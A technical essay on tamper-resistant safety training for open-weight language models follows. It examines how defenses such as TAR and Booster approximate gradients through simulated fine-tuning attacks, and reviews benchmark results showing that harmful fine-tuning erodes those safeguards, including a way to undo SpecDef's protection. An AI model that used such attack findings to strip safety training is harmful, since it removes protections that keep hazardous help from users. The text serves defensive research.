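Backpropagating through an attack requires the weights from its steps. If the attack has converged, its final weights satisfy an equation, and the defender can differentiate that equation instead of backpropagating through the steps.

The tool for this is the implicit function theorem. Suppose training minimizes a loss $L(\phi, u)$, where $\phi$ stands for the trained weights and $u$ for a setting that training leaves alone. At the minimum $\phi^*$, the gradient with respect to the trained weights is zero:

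$$\nabla_\phi L(\phi^*(u), u) = 0.$$

This holds for every nearby value of $u$, so the left side doesn't change when $u$ changes. Changing $u$ affects the gradient directly and also by moving $\phi^*$, and the two effects must cancel:

$$H\,\frac{\partial\phi^*}{\partial u} + M = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\phi^*}{\partial u} = -H^{-1}M.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the trained weights, and $M$ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes when $u$ changes and the weights stay fixed. Both matrices depend only on the end point, which any optimizer may have produced, including one whose steps software can't differentiate.

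For example, a model with a single weight $\phi$ might have the loss $2(\phi-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}u\phi^2$, where the second term is weight decay of strength $u$. The minimum is at $\phi = 4/(4+u)$, which is 0.8 when $u = 1$. At this minimum, $H = 5$ and $M = 0.8$, so the theorem gives a derivative of $-0.16$. Retraining with $u = 1.01$ confirms this, since the minimum moves to about 0.7984.

Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) applied the theorem to settings of this kind in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. In one test, they tuned a separate weight-decay strength for each weight of AlexNet, an image classifier, for a total of more than 50 million hyperparameters.

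### Solving a linear system instead of inverting the Hessian

The Hessian $H$ of a large network is too big to invert, but the outer gradient requires only $H^{-1}v$ for one vector $v$, the gradient of the outer loss at the end point. This product is the solution $x$ of the linear system $Hx = v$, which two common solvers can handle using only Hessian-vector products.

Conjugate gradient minimizes $\frac{1}{2}x\cdot Hx - x\cdot v$, which has its minimum at the solution if every eigenvalue of $H$ is positive. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product. The Neumann series is the matrix version of a geometric series:

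$$H^{-1}v = \alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^j v.$$

The Neumann series for $H^{-1}$ converges if $1-\alpha h$ lies strictly between $-1$ and 1 for every eigenvalue $h$ of $H$. Directions of low curvature converge last. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) explains that stopping after $K$ terms has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha K)$ to every eigenvalue before inverting, so directions with curvature much smaller than $1/(\alpha K)$ get too little weight.

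Lorraine and colleagues prove that the first terms of the series match the result of backpropagating through the same number of gradient steps, if those steps start at the minimum. Each term uses the same final weights, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of terms.

On a small regression problem where the true gradient could be computed, the conjugate gradient estimate was always closer to it in distance, but the Neumann series estimate often had better cosine similarity. Another experiment used a network trained to alter training images to help a classifier. The classifier's test accuracy was 92.6 percent without tuning, 94.1 percent with the identity in place of the inverse Hessian, and 94.6 percent with three Neumann terms. Conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than the identity. Most of the gain therefore came from the mixed derivatives, which the identity version keeps.

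### The starting weights drop out

A converged fine-tuning attack ends where $\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\phi^*) = 0$. The starting weights $\theta$ don't appear in this condition, so $M$ is zero and the theorem gives a gradient of zero. If the attack loss has a single minimum, this is correct, because the exact gradient is also zero.

Weight decay is part of the training loss, so changing it moves the minimum. Lorraine and colleagues limit their method to hyperparameters that change the loss surface, and say it doesn't apply straightforwardly to optimizer settings. The starting weights have the same problem, because they determine where training begins but don't change the loss.

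There is an exception when the attacker trains only some of the weights, because the loss still depends on the frozen ones. Suppose the attack loss is $\frac{1}{2}(z_1+z_2)^2$ and the attacker trains only $z_1$. The attack ends at $z_1 = -z_2$, so raising the frozen weight by 1 lowers the final value of the trained one by 1. The theorem gives the same result, with $H = M = 1$. LoRA attacks freeze all the original weights and train only additions to them, so a defender could differentiate a converged LoRA attack this way. But the attacker chooses which weights to train, and a defender who relies on this gradient has no assurance against an attacker who trains all of them.

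### Penalizing distance from the start

Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, put the starting weights back into the condition by changing the inner problem. Their method, implicit MAML, adds a penalty on the distance from $\theta$. Applied to an attack, it gives

$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi\ L_{\text{atk}}(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2.$$

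From here on $\lambda$ is the strength of this penalty and $h$ is the curvature of the attack loss along a direction. At the minimum,

$$\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\phi^*) + \lambda(\phi^*-\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \phi^* = \theta - \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\phi^*).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $J = I - \frac{1}{\lambda}HJ$ for the attack Jacobian $J$, and therefore

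$$J = \left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}H\right)^{-1},$$

with the Hessian at the end point. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the attack keeps a fraction $1/(1+h/\lambda)$ of a change to the starting weights. A strong penalty keeps almost all of it, and the Jacobian approaches the identity of the first-order estimate. A weak one keeps very little unless the direction is flat.

In the two-coordinate example with $\lambda = 1$, the fractions are $1/6$ and $1/1.1$, so the implicit gradient is $-(0.167, 0.909)$. This is exact for the penalized attacker. The ten-step attack has a meta-gradient of $-(0.001, 0.904)$, which the implicit gradient estimates with a relative error of 0.18 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. The first-order estimate has a relative error of 1.11. If the defender also penalizes half the squared distance from $(1,1)$ in the outer loss, using the implicit gradient leads to a combined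 loss of $-1.301$ and achieves 97 percent of the improvement available with the exact gradient.

As with the other estimates, the error depends on the defender's loss. For a loss of $-z_1$, the implicit gradient has length 0.167 and the exact gradient has length 0.001, a relative error of about 170. This is smaller than the first-order estimate's relative error of 1,023, but still too large for the gradient to be useful in choosing a step size.

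The evidence that implicit gradients work with neural networks comes from few-shot learning. Rajeswaran and colleagues used five conjugate-gradient iterations for each gradient. On Omniglot, with twenty characters to tell apart and one example of each, their accuracy was 94.5 percent when the inner loop used gradient descent and 96.2 percent when it used a second-order optimizer. This compares with 95.8 percent for full MAML and 89.4 percent for the first-order version in earlier papers. On Mini-ImageNet with one example per class, all the methods were within about two points of each other, roughly the size of the error bars.

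Memory use didn't depend on the number of inner steps, whereas full MAML filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps. But the networks were small, and in few-shot learning the penalty doesn't approximate someone else's behavior.

### Early stopping as a distance penalty

A real attacker is unlikely to add this penalty. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero rather than $\theta$, so it doesn't keep them near their starting values. An attacker who wants to preserve the model's general abilities has some reason to stay close to the original weights, but doesn't need this penalty to do so.

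Most attackers do stop before convergence, though, and stopping early also keeps the weights near their start. Along a direction with curvature $h$, gradient descent keeps a fraction $(1-\eta h)^K$ of a change, which is close to $e^{-\eta Kh}$ when $\eta h$ is small. The penalized attack keeps $1/(1+h/\lambda)$. For low curvature these fractions are approximately $1-\eta Kh$ and $1-h/\lambda$, so they match if

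$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

This is the source of $\lambda = 1$ in the example, where $\eta K = 0.1\times 10$. The match gets worse as curvature rises:

| $\eta Kh$ | Fraction kept after early stopping | Fraction kept with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.091 |

The largest difference between the two fractions is about 0.20, near $\eta Kh = 2.5$, but their ratio grows without limit. A defender who uses the penalized attacker will therefore overestimate how much protection survives in steep directions. Tuning $\lambda$ helps only a little. In the two-coordinate example, no value of $\lambda$ brings the relative error below about 0.13, and the defender would need the exact gradient to find the best value.

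The discrepancy is worse for long attacks. For an attack of 500 steps, the matching penalty is $\lambda = 0.02$ and the estimate is $-(0.004, 0.167)$, but the exact second component is $-0.0066$. The estimate has almost the right direction but is 25 times too large.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps to ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the weights with strength $\lambda$. It proves that for linear regression, if training time equals $1/\lambda$, the early-stopped solution has at most 1.69 times the risk (the expected squared error) of the ridge solution. This theorem is often used as a reason to treat early stopping and distance penalties as interchangeable, but it doesn't bound the ratio between the two Jacobians, which is the quantity that matters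 to a defender and can be enormous, as the table shows.

*Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) points out that replacing the inner loss by its linear approximation at $\theta$ turns the penalized problem into the one in MAML, whose solution is one gradient step with learning rate $1/\lambda$. Without the approximation, the penalized attack and the single gradient step differ. With $\lambda = 10$ in the example, the penalized attack keeps 0.667 of a change in the first coordinate, while one step at a learning rate of 0.1 keeps 0.5.

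The rule $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update, so a penalty that treats all weights alike poorly describes an Adam attack stopped early. Rajeswaran and colleagues allow $\lambda$ to be a vector or a matrix, which could reflect Adam's rescaling at one moment, but that rescaling changes throughout the run.

### Models with many minima

A language model has far more weights than an attacker's dataset constrains, so the attack loss may have a connected set of minima instead of a single one. In that case, the loss is constant along the set, so the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero and no inverse, and the basic form of the theorem doesn't apply.

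Vicol and colleagues examine this case for outer variables that appear in the inner loss. The equation $HJ = -M$ now has many solutions, because adding a matrix whose columns lie along flat directions to $J$ doesn't change $HJ$. They take the smallest solution, which uses the pseudoinverse of $H$ (the inverse on the curved directions and zero on the flat ones), and call the resulting gradient exact.

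This convention gives the wrong answer for starting weights. Since $M$ is zero, the smallest solution, given by the pseudoinverse, is $J = 0$, but changes to the starting weights along flat directions remain in full after the attack. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its start, as Vicol and colleagues also note, so the attack Jacobian is the projection onto the flat directions.

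The two-coordinate example shows this when the second curvature is zero. An attack of any length then leaves the second coordinate at its starting value, and a converged attack ends at $(0, \theta_2)$. The exact meta-gradient is $-(0,1)$, but the pseudoinverse gives zero. The penalized attack gives $-(0.167, 1)$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $-(0.020, 1)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$, and approaches the exact meta-gradient as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The distance penalty therefore describes a fully converged attack better when there are many minima than when there is one, because with many minima the exact gradient isn't zero.

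In a neural network, the set of minima is generally curved, and gradient descent may not end at the minimum nearest to where it started. Vicol and colleagues describe extending such results to neural networks as an active research area. The flat directions at the end of a real attack would still be a reasonable place to look for changes that survive it, but the simple projection formula is only an approximation there.

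Many minima also make warm-starting risky, which means continuing the inner training from its previous result instead of restarting it. Researchers who tune hyperparameters often do this to save time. Vicol and colleagues showed how much the weights can retain from earlier rounds by training a digit classifier on a single synthetic image while an outer loop kept changing the image. The warm-started classifier reached 90.8 percent accuracy on the real data, but only 12.9 percent after retraining from scratch on the final image.

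A defender who warm-starts simulated attacks faces the same difficulty, because the attacked weights depend on earlier versions of the model, while a real attacker starts from the released one. If the penalized loss is strongly convex, a fully converged attack reaches its single minimum from any starting point. Most simulated attacks instead run for a fixed number of steps from the current weights. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) notes that Vicol and colleagues did not cover fixed-length runs without warm-starting.

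### Unfinished attacks, inexact solves and negative curvature

In practice the defender stops the penalized attack at a distance $\delta$ from its minimum and solves the linear system with an error of length $\delta'$. Rajeswaran and colleagues bound the result. Let $g_\lambda$ be the exact gradient for the penalized attacker. Then

$$\lVert\hat g - g_\lambda\rVert \le \left(\frac{2\lambda\rho B}{\mu^2}+\frac{\lambda S}{\mu}\right)\delta + \delta'.$$

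The bound assumes that the defender's gradient has length at most $B$ and changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance, that the Hessian of the attack loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance, and that the penalized loss has curvature of at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction. It also requires $\delta < \mu/(2\rho)$. Its first term comes from computing the Hessian at the wrong point, and its second from computing the defender's gradient there. When both errors go to zero, the estimate converges to $g_\lambda$, which in the two-coordinate example still differs from the ten-step meta-gradient by 18 percent.

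Convergence can take more steps than the attack that the penalty represents. With $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ and the attacker's learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent covers about $1/K$ of the remaining distance along the flattest directions. Covering 99 percent of the initial distance takes about $4.6K$ steps, or 9,200 for a 2,000-step attack. A faster optimizer would need fewer steps, and implicit differentiation allows the defender to use one.

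The linear solve can also converge slowly in flat directions. In the example, the system's matrix $I + H/\lambda$ has eigenvalues 6 and 1.1. Conjugate gradient solves the system exactly in two iterations because there are only two eigenvalues. The Neumann series with $\alpha = 0.25$ gives $-(0.172, 0.727)$ after five terms and $-(0.167, 0.873)$ after ten. The second component, which converges more slowly, is the one in which protection survives the attack.

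In a large model, the number of iterations depends on the ratio of that matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The ratio is about $2K$ if the attack loss is flat in some directions and has curvature near $2/\eta$, the most a stable attack allows, in others. The Neumann series then needs on the order of $2K$ terms, which takes about as much computation as backpropagating through the whole attack. Conjugate gradient needs on the order of $\sqrt{2K}$ iterations, about 63 for a 2,000-step attack, so it would take much less computation if the defender can avoid the instability that Lorraine and colleagues found.

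Negative curvature causes a worse problem than slow convergence. Suppose the second coordinate of the example has curvature $-1$. By the formula, the attack doubles a change in that coordinate when $\lambda = 2$, which is plausible, since ten steps of gradient descent multiply the change by 2.6. When $\lambda = 1$, the penalty cancels the curvature, the penalized loss has no minimum, and the formula divides by zero. When $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula gives a factor of $-1$, which has the wrong sign because the stationary point it describes is a maximum along that direction. Conjugate gradient can break down on such a system, and the Neumann series diverges.

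The remedy is to make $\lambda$ larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature. But a larger $\lambda$ corresponds to a shorter attack, so the defender gets a well-behaved gradient by defending against a weaker attacker. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a 2,000-step attack corresponds to $\lambda = 50$. If the loss had a curvature of $-500$ at some point during the attack, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 500, which corresponds to fewer than 200 steps.

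Much of the theory of implicit differentiation avoids this problem by assuming that the inner loss is strongly convex. Sow, Ji and Liang (2022) defend this assumption in *On the Convergence Theory for Hessian-Free Bilevel Algorithms* for few-shot learning, where the inner loop may train only the last layer of a classifier. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold when a fine-tuning attack trains all the weights of a language model.

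### Defenses that could use implicit gradients

A limited literature search found no defense against malicious fine-tuning, for language or image models, that computes its meta-gradient by implicit differentiation. Some defenses have objectives that suggest this approach. *IMMA* (2023), which protects text-to-image models from learning unwanted concepts such as an artist's style, defines an inner problem that minimizes the adaptation loss over whichever weights the attack modifies, and an outer problem that maximizes the same loss over the original weights. For attacks that leave the original weights frozen, $\theta$ appears in the inner condition, so the implicit function theorem would apply without a distance penalty.

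*GIFT* (2025), another defense for image models, also has two levels, but its inner problem trains the model on safe images and its outer problem adjusts certain layers to block the malicious concept. *GIFT* solves this two-level problem by repeated gradient updates. An implicit gradient through the inner problem would describe how the model responds to training on safe data, not to an attack.

How much computation implicit gradients would save depends on where a defense measures its loss. TAR can measure it at 16 points along a 64-step attack. One exact backward pass collects the gradients from all 16 points with 64 Hessian-vector products. Implicit gradients would take 80, with five conjugate-gradient iterations at each point, so they would save only memory. PATCHER measures the loss only at the end of a 300-step attack, so five iterations would replace 300 products.

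## How gradient error relates to measured resistance

A more accurate meta-gradient takes more computation, and the defender benefits only if the resulting model resists real attacks better. The argument for expecting this depends on three claims. First, the approximate gradient points in a different direction from the exact one. Second, training with it therefore stops at worse weights, where the post-attack loss is higher or the model is less useful than it could have been. Third, those weights resist a real attacker less well.

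The direct test would be to train one defense twice, with the same attacks, loss and data, and change only how the defender computes the gradient. Tamirisa and colleagues report no such run for TAR, and Henderson and colleagues report none for MLAC. SEAM's radius experiment comes closest, but SEAM does not simulate an attack, so the evidence for each claim is so far indirect.

### Errors that the outer optimizer absorbs

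It is unknown how much the gradient estimates in TAR, Booster, SEAM and PATCHER differ in direction from the exact gradient on a language model. Some of the error may not matter, because defenders rarely apply the gradient unchanged. For example, TAR's outer loop uses a version of AdamW, which rescales each weight's update, so making every gradient too long or too short by the same factor barely changes the update.

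AdamW can even remove the effect of some errors in the gradient's direction. In the two-coordinate example with the loss $-z_1-z_2$, the exact meta-gradient is $-(0.001, 0.904)$ and the first-order estimate is $-(1,1)$. AdamW divides each coordinate by its own typical size, so both gradients produce the same step, with equal movement along each coordinate. The estimate's relative error of 1.11 then makes no difference, because AdamW discards the relative sizes of the coordinates, which made the exact gradient better.

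This works only because the steep and flat directions coincide with individual weights. In a different example, the attack loss is steep when both weights rise together and flat when one rises as the other falls, and the defender's gradient is equally large along both directions. The exact meta-gradient is about $-(0.640, -0.639)$, and the first-order estimate is $-(1.414, 0)$. AdamW changes only the first weight when it uses the estimate, but with the exact gradient it raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount. A small step with the estimate achieves 71 percent of the decrease from a step of equal length with the exact gradient, as with plain gradient descent. The eigenvectors of a language model's Hessian are unlikely to line up with individual weights, so AdamW probably corrects only part of the error.

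Both kinds of error matter again when there is a second loss. TAR adds the gradient of its usefulness loss to the resistance gradient before AdamW rescales the sum. If the resistance gradient is too long by a constant factor, the defender can correct this by tuning the weight on that gradient. Tamirisa and colleagues used a weight of 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, 3 for chemical security and 0.1 for refusals. But if the factor changes as training reshapes the attack loss, no single weight is right. Errors in individual coordinates also matter, because AdamW can settle only where the combined gradient is zero. So with the earlier distance penalty, it ends at the same points as plain gradient descent, including the poor one at $(2,2)$ for the first-order estimate.

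### Where training stops

Without a second loss, a defender can use a very inaccurate gradient and still stop at the right weights. First-order training on a single attack stops when $\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K) = 0$. The exact meta-gradient is the transposed attack Jacobian times this gradient, so it is zero at the same weights. If the Jacobian is invertible, the two methods have the same stopping points. They may still reach different ones, and an estimate with the wrong sign can move the weights away from a point that the exact gradient would move them toward.

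TAR's refusal defense seems to have come close to such a point. After 100 outer updates, the attacked copies preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in nearly every pair throughout the simulated attack. The biosecurity defense brought entropy close to its maximum at every step of the simulated attack. The first-order estimate was evidently good enough to minimize the post-attack loss in both cases.

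Yet the refusal defense did poorly against real attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model for 10 passes over 541 harmful conversations from a dataset that TAR had not used. The average attack success rate was then 63.9 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was already less safe than the original, with a success rate of 31.4 percent compared with 14.7 percent.

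Most of this failure must have come from differences between the simulated attack and the real one, which used different data and ran for about 170 to 340 steps instead of 64. The post-attack loss was already close to its minimum, so a more accurate gradient could hardly have lowered it. But a more accurate gradient might have led to other weights with an equally low loss that transferred better or kept the model more useful. TAR lowered the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 8.1 to 6.3, and a poor gradient could be partly responsible.

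### TAR with cross-entropy and with entropy

TAR failed to minimize one of the losses that Tamirisa and colleagues tried. Rewarding high cross-entropy raised the attacker's loss only in the first few steps of the simulated attack, whereas rewarding high entropy eventually raised it throughout the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues explain that the defender should flatten the attacker's loss at a high value instead of just raising its starting point. High entropy after an attack does this because the model then can't predict hazardous text well. But TAR also measured the cross-entropy loss at later attack steps, where a high value would have been just as good. The defender's goal therefore doesn't fully explain why training with cross-entropy failed to achieve it. They also capped the cross-entropy loss, which should have reduced its tendency to make training diverge.

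Another explanation is the bias of the first-order estimate. In a short attack, this bias halves the part of the update that shrinks the attacker's gradient but doesn't halve the part that raises the initial loss. The loss would then start high but still be easy to lower, as Tamirisa and colleagues observed.

However, the bias can't be the whole cause, because TAR used the same identity Jacobian with the entropy loss and succeeded. In the two-coordinate example, the estimate is also more accurate when the defender maximizes the attacker's own loss, so if gradient error alone determined the outcome, the cross-entropy defense should have done better than the entropy defense.

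A third possibility is that the cross-entropy defense received too weak a signal from the later steps. As the attacker makes progress, the gradient of its loss shrinks toward zero. In the two-coordinate example, it is 55 times smaller after ten steps than at the start. TAR averages gradients from many points along the attack, so a defender who maximizes the same loss mostly follows the early ones. By contrast, the gradient of the entropy need not vanish where the attacker succeeds.

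Two further runs with the cross-entropy loss would distinguish between these explanations. The first would use the exact meta-gradient. If the attacker's loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack, the bias of the first-order estimate had caused the problem. The second would keep the first-order estimate but rescale the gradients from all sampled points to the same length before averaging them. If the attacker's loss stayed high in that run, the late gradients had been too weak. If neither run helped, the cause would be something else about the cross-entropy loss.

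### Erosion under continued training

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether defenses last when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. An automated judge scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

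In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average. A safe model starts near zero and can hardly get safer, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. The main exception was VAA, a defense that trains refusals under small changes to the weights. On one model, Zephyr-7B, the harmfulness score with VAA never exceeded 0.069, but the defended model also began with much lower accuracy on general questions than the undefended one (0.425 compared with 0.664).

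Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the defenses' objectives. They surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each protects against a limited version of the attacker, such as a bounded change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Nothing maintains that protection after release, so enough training moves the weights outside the protected region. This would happen even if the defender computed every gradient exactly.

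Their experiment gives another reason not to blame gradient error in general for the loss of protection, because protection also eroded in four of the six defenses that have no attack Jacobian to approximate. Only the other two, Booster and CTRAP, take a simulated attack step during training. CTRAP trains the model to produce useless output after that step, so that harmful training ruins the model. Of the four that don't simulate an attack, three train the model under small disturbances to its activations or weights, and SDD trains it to answer harmful prompts with unrelated text.

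An inaccurate gradient could still make protection fail sooner. Zloczower and colleagues could not test this, because they did not include TAR, MLAC or any other defense that simulates more than one step. They also ran each attack with only one random seed.

### Curvature in defended models

The first-order estimate is accurate if a defense works by flattening the attack loss. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the opposite kind of defense, which makes the loss so sharply curved that only tiny learning rates are stable.

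The largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, provably contributes to a lower bound on the largest curvature. In the existing defenses examined, these values were close to those of the original model, and there was no sign that the defenses work by inflating curvature. The attacker's gradients were often larger than usual at the start, but against successful defenses such as RepNoise, training later entered a region with small gradients where the loss stopped changing.

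Rosati and colleagues suggest that the defenses create directions in which the harmful loss in particular is unusually flat. To test this, they raised the curvature of defended models without changing the models' output, then fine-tuned them on hazardous text. Without this change, TAR's harmful accuracy was still only 30 percent after 510 steps, where guessing gives 25 percent. With it, accuracy averaged 51 percent after about 70 steps, although at least one run badly damaged the model. The change also sped up the attack on an undefended model, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the effect does not depend on the defenses.

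Tamirisa and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its harmful accuracy rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. Flatness specific to the harmful loss would fit this result, because a model with sharply curved losses everywhere would be hard to train on any subject.

If this account is right, the first-order estimate should become more accurate in the flat directions as the defense takes hold. It would still be wrong in any remaining steep directions, which Rosati and colleagues think stop an attacker from simply raising the learning rate. Their evidence for flatness is also indirect. Ordinary singular values leave the lower bound on curvature unchanged, but they don't rule out curvature far above it. Settling how accurate TAR's gradient was would require measuring Hessian-vector products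 along an attack on a TAR model.

Rosati and colleagues also built a defense, SpecDef, that needs no meta-gradient. It rescales weight matrices to increase curvature and adds layers to keep the model's output the same. At a high enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model within about 10 steps. But they prove that an informed attacker can undo this protection by enlarging the model, with an overhead that grows linearly with model size. A defense built without any simulated attack can therefore score very well in a standard test but fail against an attacker who adapts.

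### One-step and multi-step defenses under the same attacks

Gradient error doesn't clearly predict whether a defense that simulates one step should do better or worse than one that simulates many, because which gradient is more accurate depends on the defender's loss. In the two-coordinate example, suppose both defenders want the gradient for a ten-step attack. For the loss $-z_1-z_2$, differentiating one step exactly gives a relative error of 0.56, about half that of a first-order estimate from all ten steps. For a defender who maximizes the attacker's loss, the one-step gradient has an error of about 15, while the ten-step first-order estimate has an error of 0.12.

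TamperBench includes both kinds of defense. Hossain and colleagues trained Booster, TAR and five other defenses on three models with about 8 billion weights, using the settings from the original papers. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that reduced general accuracy by no more than 10 percent. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answers.

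TAR, the multi-step defense, lowered the average score over malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Booster's score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR therefore did slightly better on one model, but the attacks defeated both defenses almost completely, so their ranking is weak evidence of which one approximates the gradient better.

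The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released did somewhat better, with a worst-case score of 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. However, its accuracy on a general benchmark before any attack was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues trace 0.08 of that drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. A less capable model gives harmful answers that are less specific and less convincing, so part of the lower worst-case score may reflect lost ability instead of resistance.

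Rosati and colleagues compared TAR with defenses that don't simulate an attack. They counted the fine-tuning steps needed to reach 60 percent harmful accuracy at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, TAR was the most resistant, with 31 percent accuracy after 510 steps. At the four higher rates, it lasted between 66 and 126 steps on average, while an undefended model lasted between 10 and 30. GradDiff, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate an attack, lasted between 50 and 223, with large differences between runs.

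These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tamirisa and colleagues, who found an average harmful accuracy of 35.2 percent after 500-step attacks. GradDiff also did about as well as TAR at the higher learning rates without simulating an attack, which makes it doubtful that simulating 64 steps with a first-order gradient protected TAR there.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data, on Booster and the one-step version of TAR from the T-Vaccine code. Tuning the defense settings lowered Booster's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 and the TAR version's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses still scored at least 0.82. A one-step defense can therefore work well against a mild attack but fail against a strong one. This is consistent with its objective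 covering too little of the attack, but the strong attack also used far more harmful data.

### Differences that can hide the effect of the gradient

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gradient estimate, because the defenses also differ in their losses, data, attack lengths and computation. Experiments on single defenses show how large the effects of these other differences can be.

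The data used in the simulated attacks, for example, can change measured resistance even when the gradient estimate stays the same. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to attacks that combine training on harmless text with training on hazardous text. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one attack of this type to the simulated ones, harmful accuracy after such attacks fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. Tuning mattered as much in TamperBench, where new settings alone changed Booster's result against the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A researcher who tuned one estimator carefully and left another at its default settings could easily mistake the benefit of tuning for the benefit of a better gradient.

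Attack length is harder to separate, as in the experiments on TAR and PATCHER, because changing it also changes the objective.

Defenses differ greatly in how much computation they use to simulate attacks. TAR simulates 48,000 attack steps over 750 outer updates, or 64 per update, while Booster simulates one per update. If an exact gradient takes five times as long to compute as a first-order one, a defender with a fixed compute budget could instead make five times as many first-order updates or simulate more varied attacks. Comparing estimators after equal numbers of updates therefore shows only whether a more accurate gradient helps at all. They must also be compared at equal computation to show whether it helps more than using the extra computation in these other ways.

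The evaluation can also hide differences between defenses, since every defense appears to succeed against a test attack that is too weak and fails against one that is too strong. Zloczower and colleagues measure harmfulness at 21 points during each attack instead of choosing a single stopping point. If a better gradient only delayed an attack's success from step 100 to step 300, the delay would appear in these measurements but not in the score after 3,375 steps.

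### A matched experiment

A language model with 100 million weights would be large enough to learn a restricted subject and small enough for exact gradients. With Adam as the simulated attacker, storing the weights and running averages at four bytes per number takes 1.2 gigabytes per step, or 77 gigabytes for a 64-step attack. Saving every eighth step and recomputing the rest would reduce this to about 19 gigabytes. If a Hessian-vector product takes as long as three gradients, an exact update takes about five times as long as a first-order one. In every version of the defense, the simulated attacker should use a larger $\epsilon$ in Adam than usual, so that weights with almost no gradient don't dominate the exact meta-gradient.

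All versions would start from the same weights and use the same defender's loss, attack data, data order and sampled points along the attack. They would differ only in the gradient:

- The main comparison is the one suggested earlier for TAR, between backward passes through 0, 8 and all 64 steps of the same simulated attack.
- Two more versions would mix the exact gradient with the first-order estimate. One would take the exact direction and the estimate's length, and the other would take the estimate's direction and the exact length. They would show which kind of error matters.
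- A last version would add random noise to the exact gradient until its relative error matched that of the first-order estimate. Noise partly cancels over many updates, so a worse result for the first-order estimate would point to a consistent bias.

Each version needs its own search over the outer learning rate and the weight on resistance, with the same number of trials. Because a defender can trade usefulness for resistance, a fair comparison requires models that are equally accurate on ordinary tasks. Repeating the main comparison with cross-entropy and entropy as the defender's loss would also test the explanations for TAR's result.

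For every version, the researchers would compute the relative gradient error and cosine similarity against the exact gradient at the current weights during training. After training, they would measure the post-attack loss on new simulated attacks. They would then run real attacks on unfamiliar data, with several optimizers and learning rates, until the defended model was as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack.

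The results would show which step of the argument fails, if any. If the first-order estimate has a high cosine similarity throughout, its direction is not a serious problem. If the similarity is low but the post-attack loss and usefulness match those of the exact version, the error does little harm to training. If the exact version reaches a lower post-attack loss but real attacks succeed just as quickly, the simulated attack is a poor model of the real one, and the defender should use the computation for longer or more varied simulated attacks. Gradient error explains some of the weakness of current defenses only if the exact version also lasts longer against real attacks.

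The experiment would need many repetitions. In one of Rosati and colleagues' tests, attacks on TAR took 66 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 25. With that much variation, detecting a delay of 25 steps with 80 percent probability takes about 16 runs per version. Training the defense with different random seeds would add further variation.

A small model may also have different curvature from a large one. To check this, researchers could compute the exact meta-gradient for a few simulated attacks on a released model with billions of weights and compare it with the first-order estimate. They would not need to train another defense, and these few comparisons would test the claim that the estimate points the wrong way.
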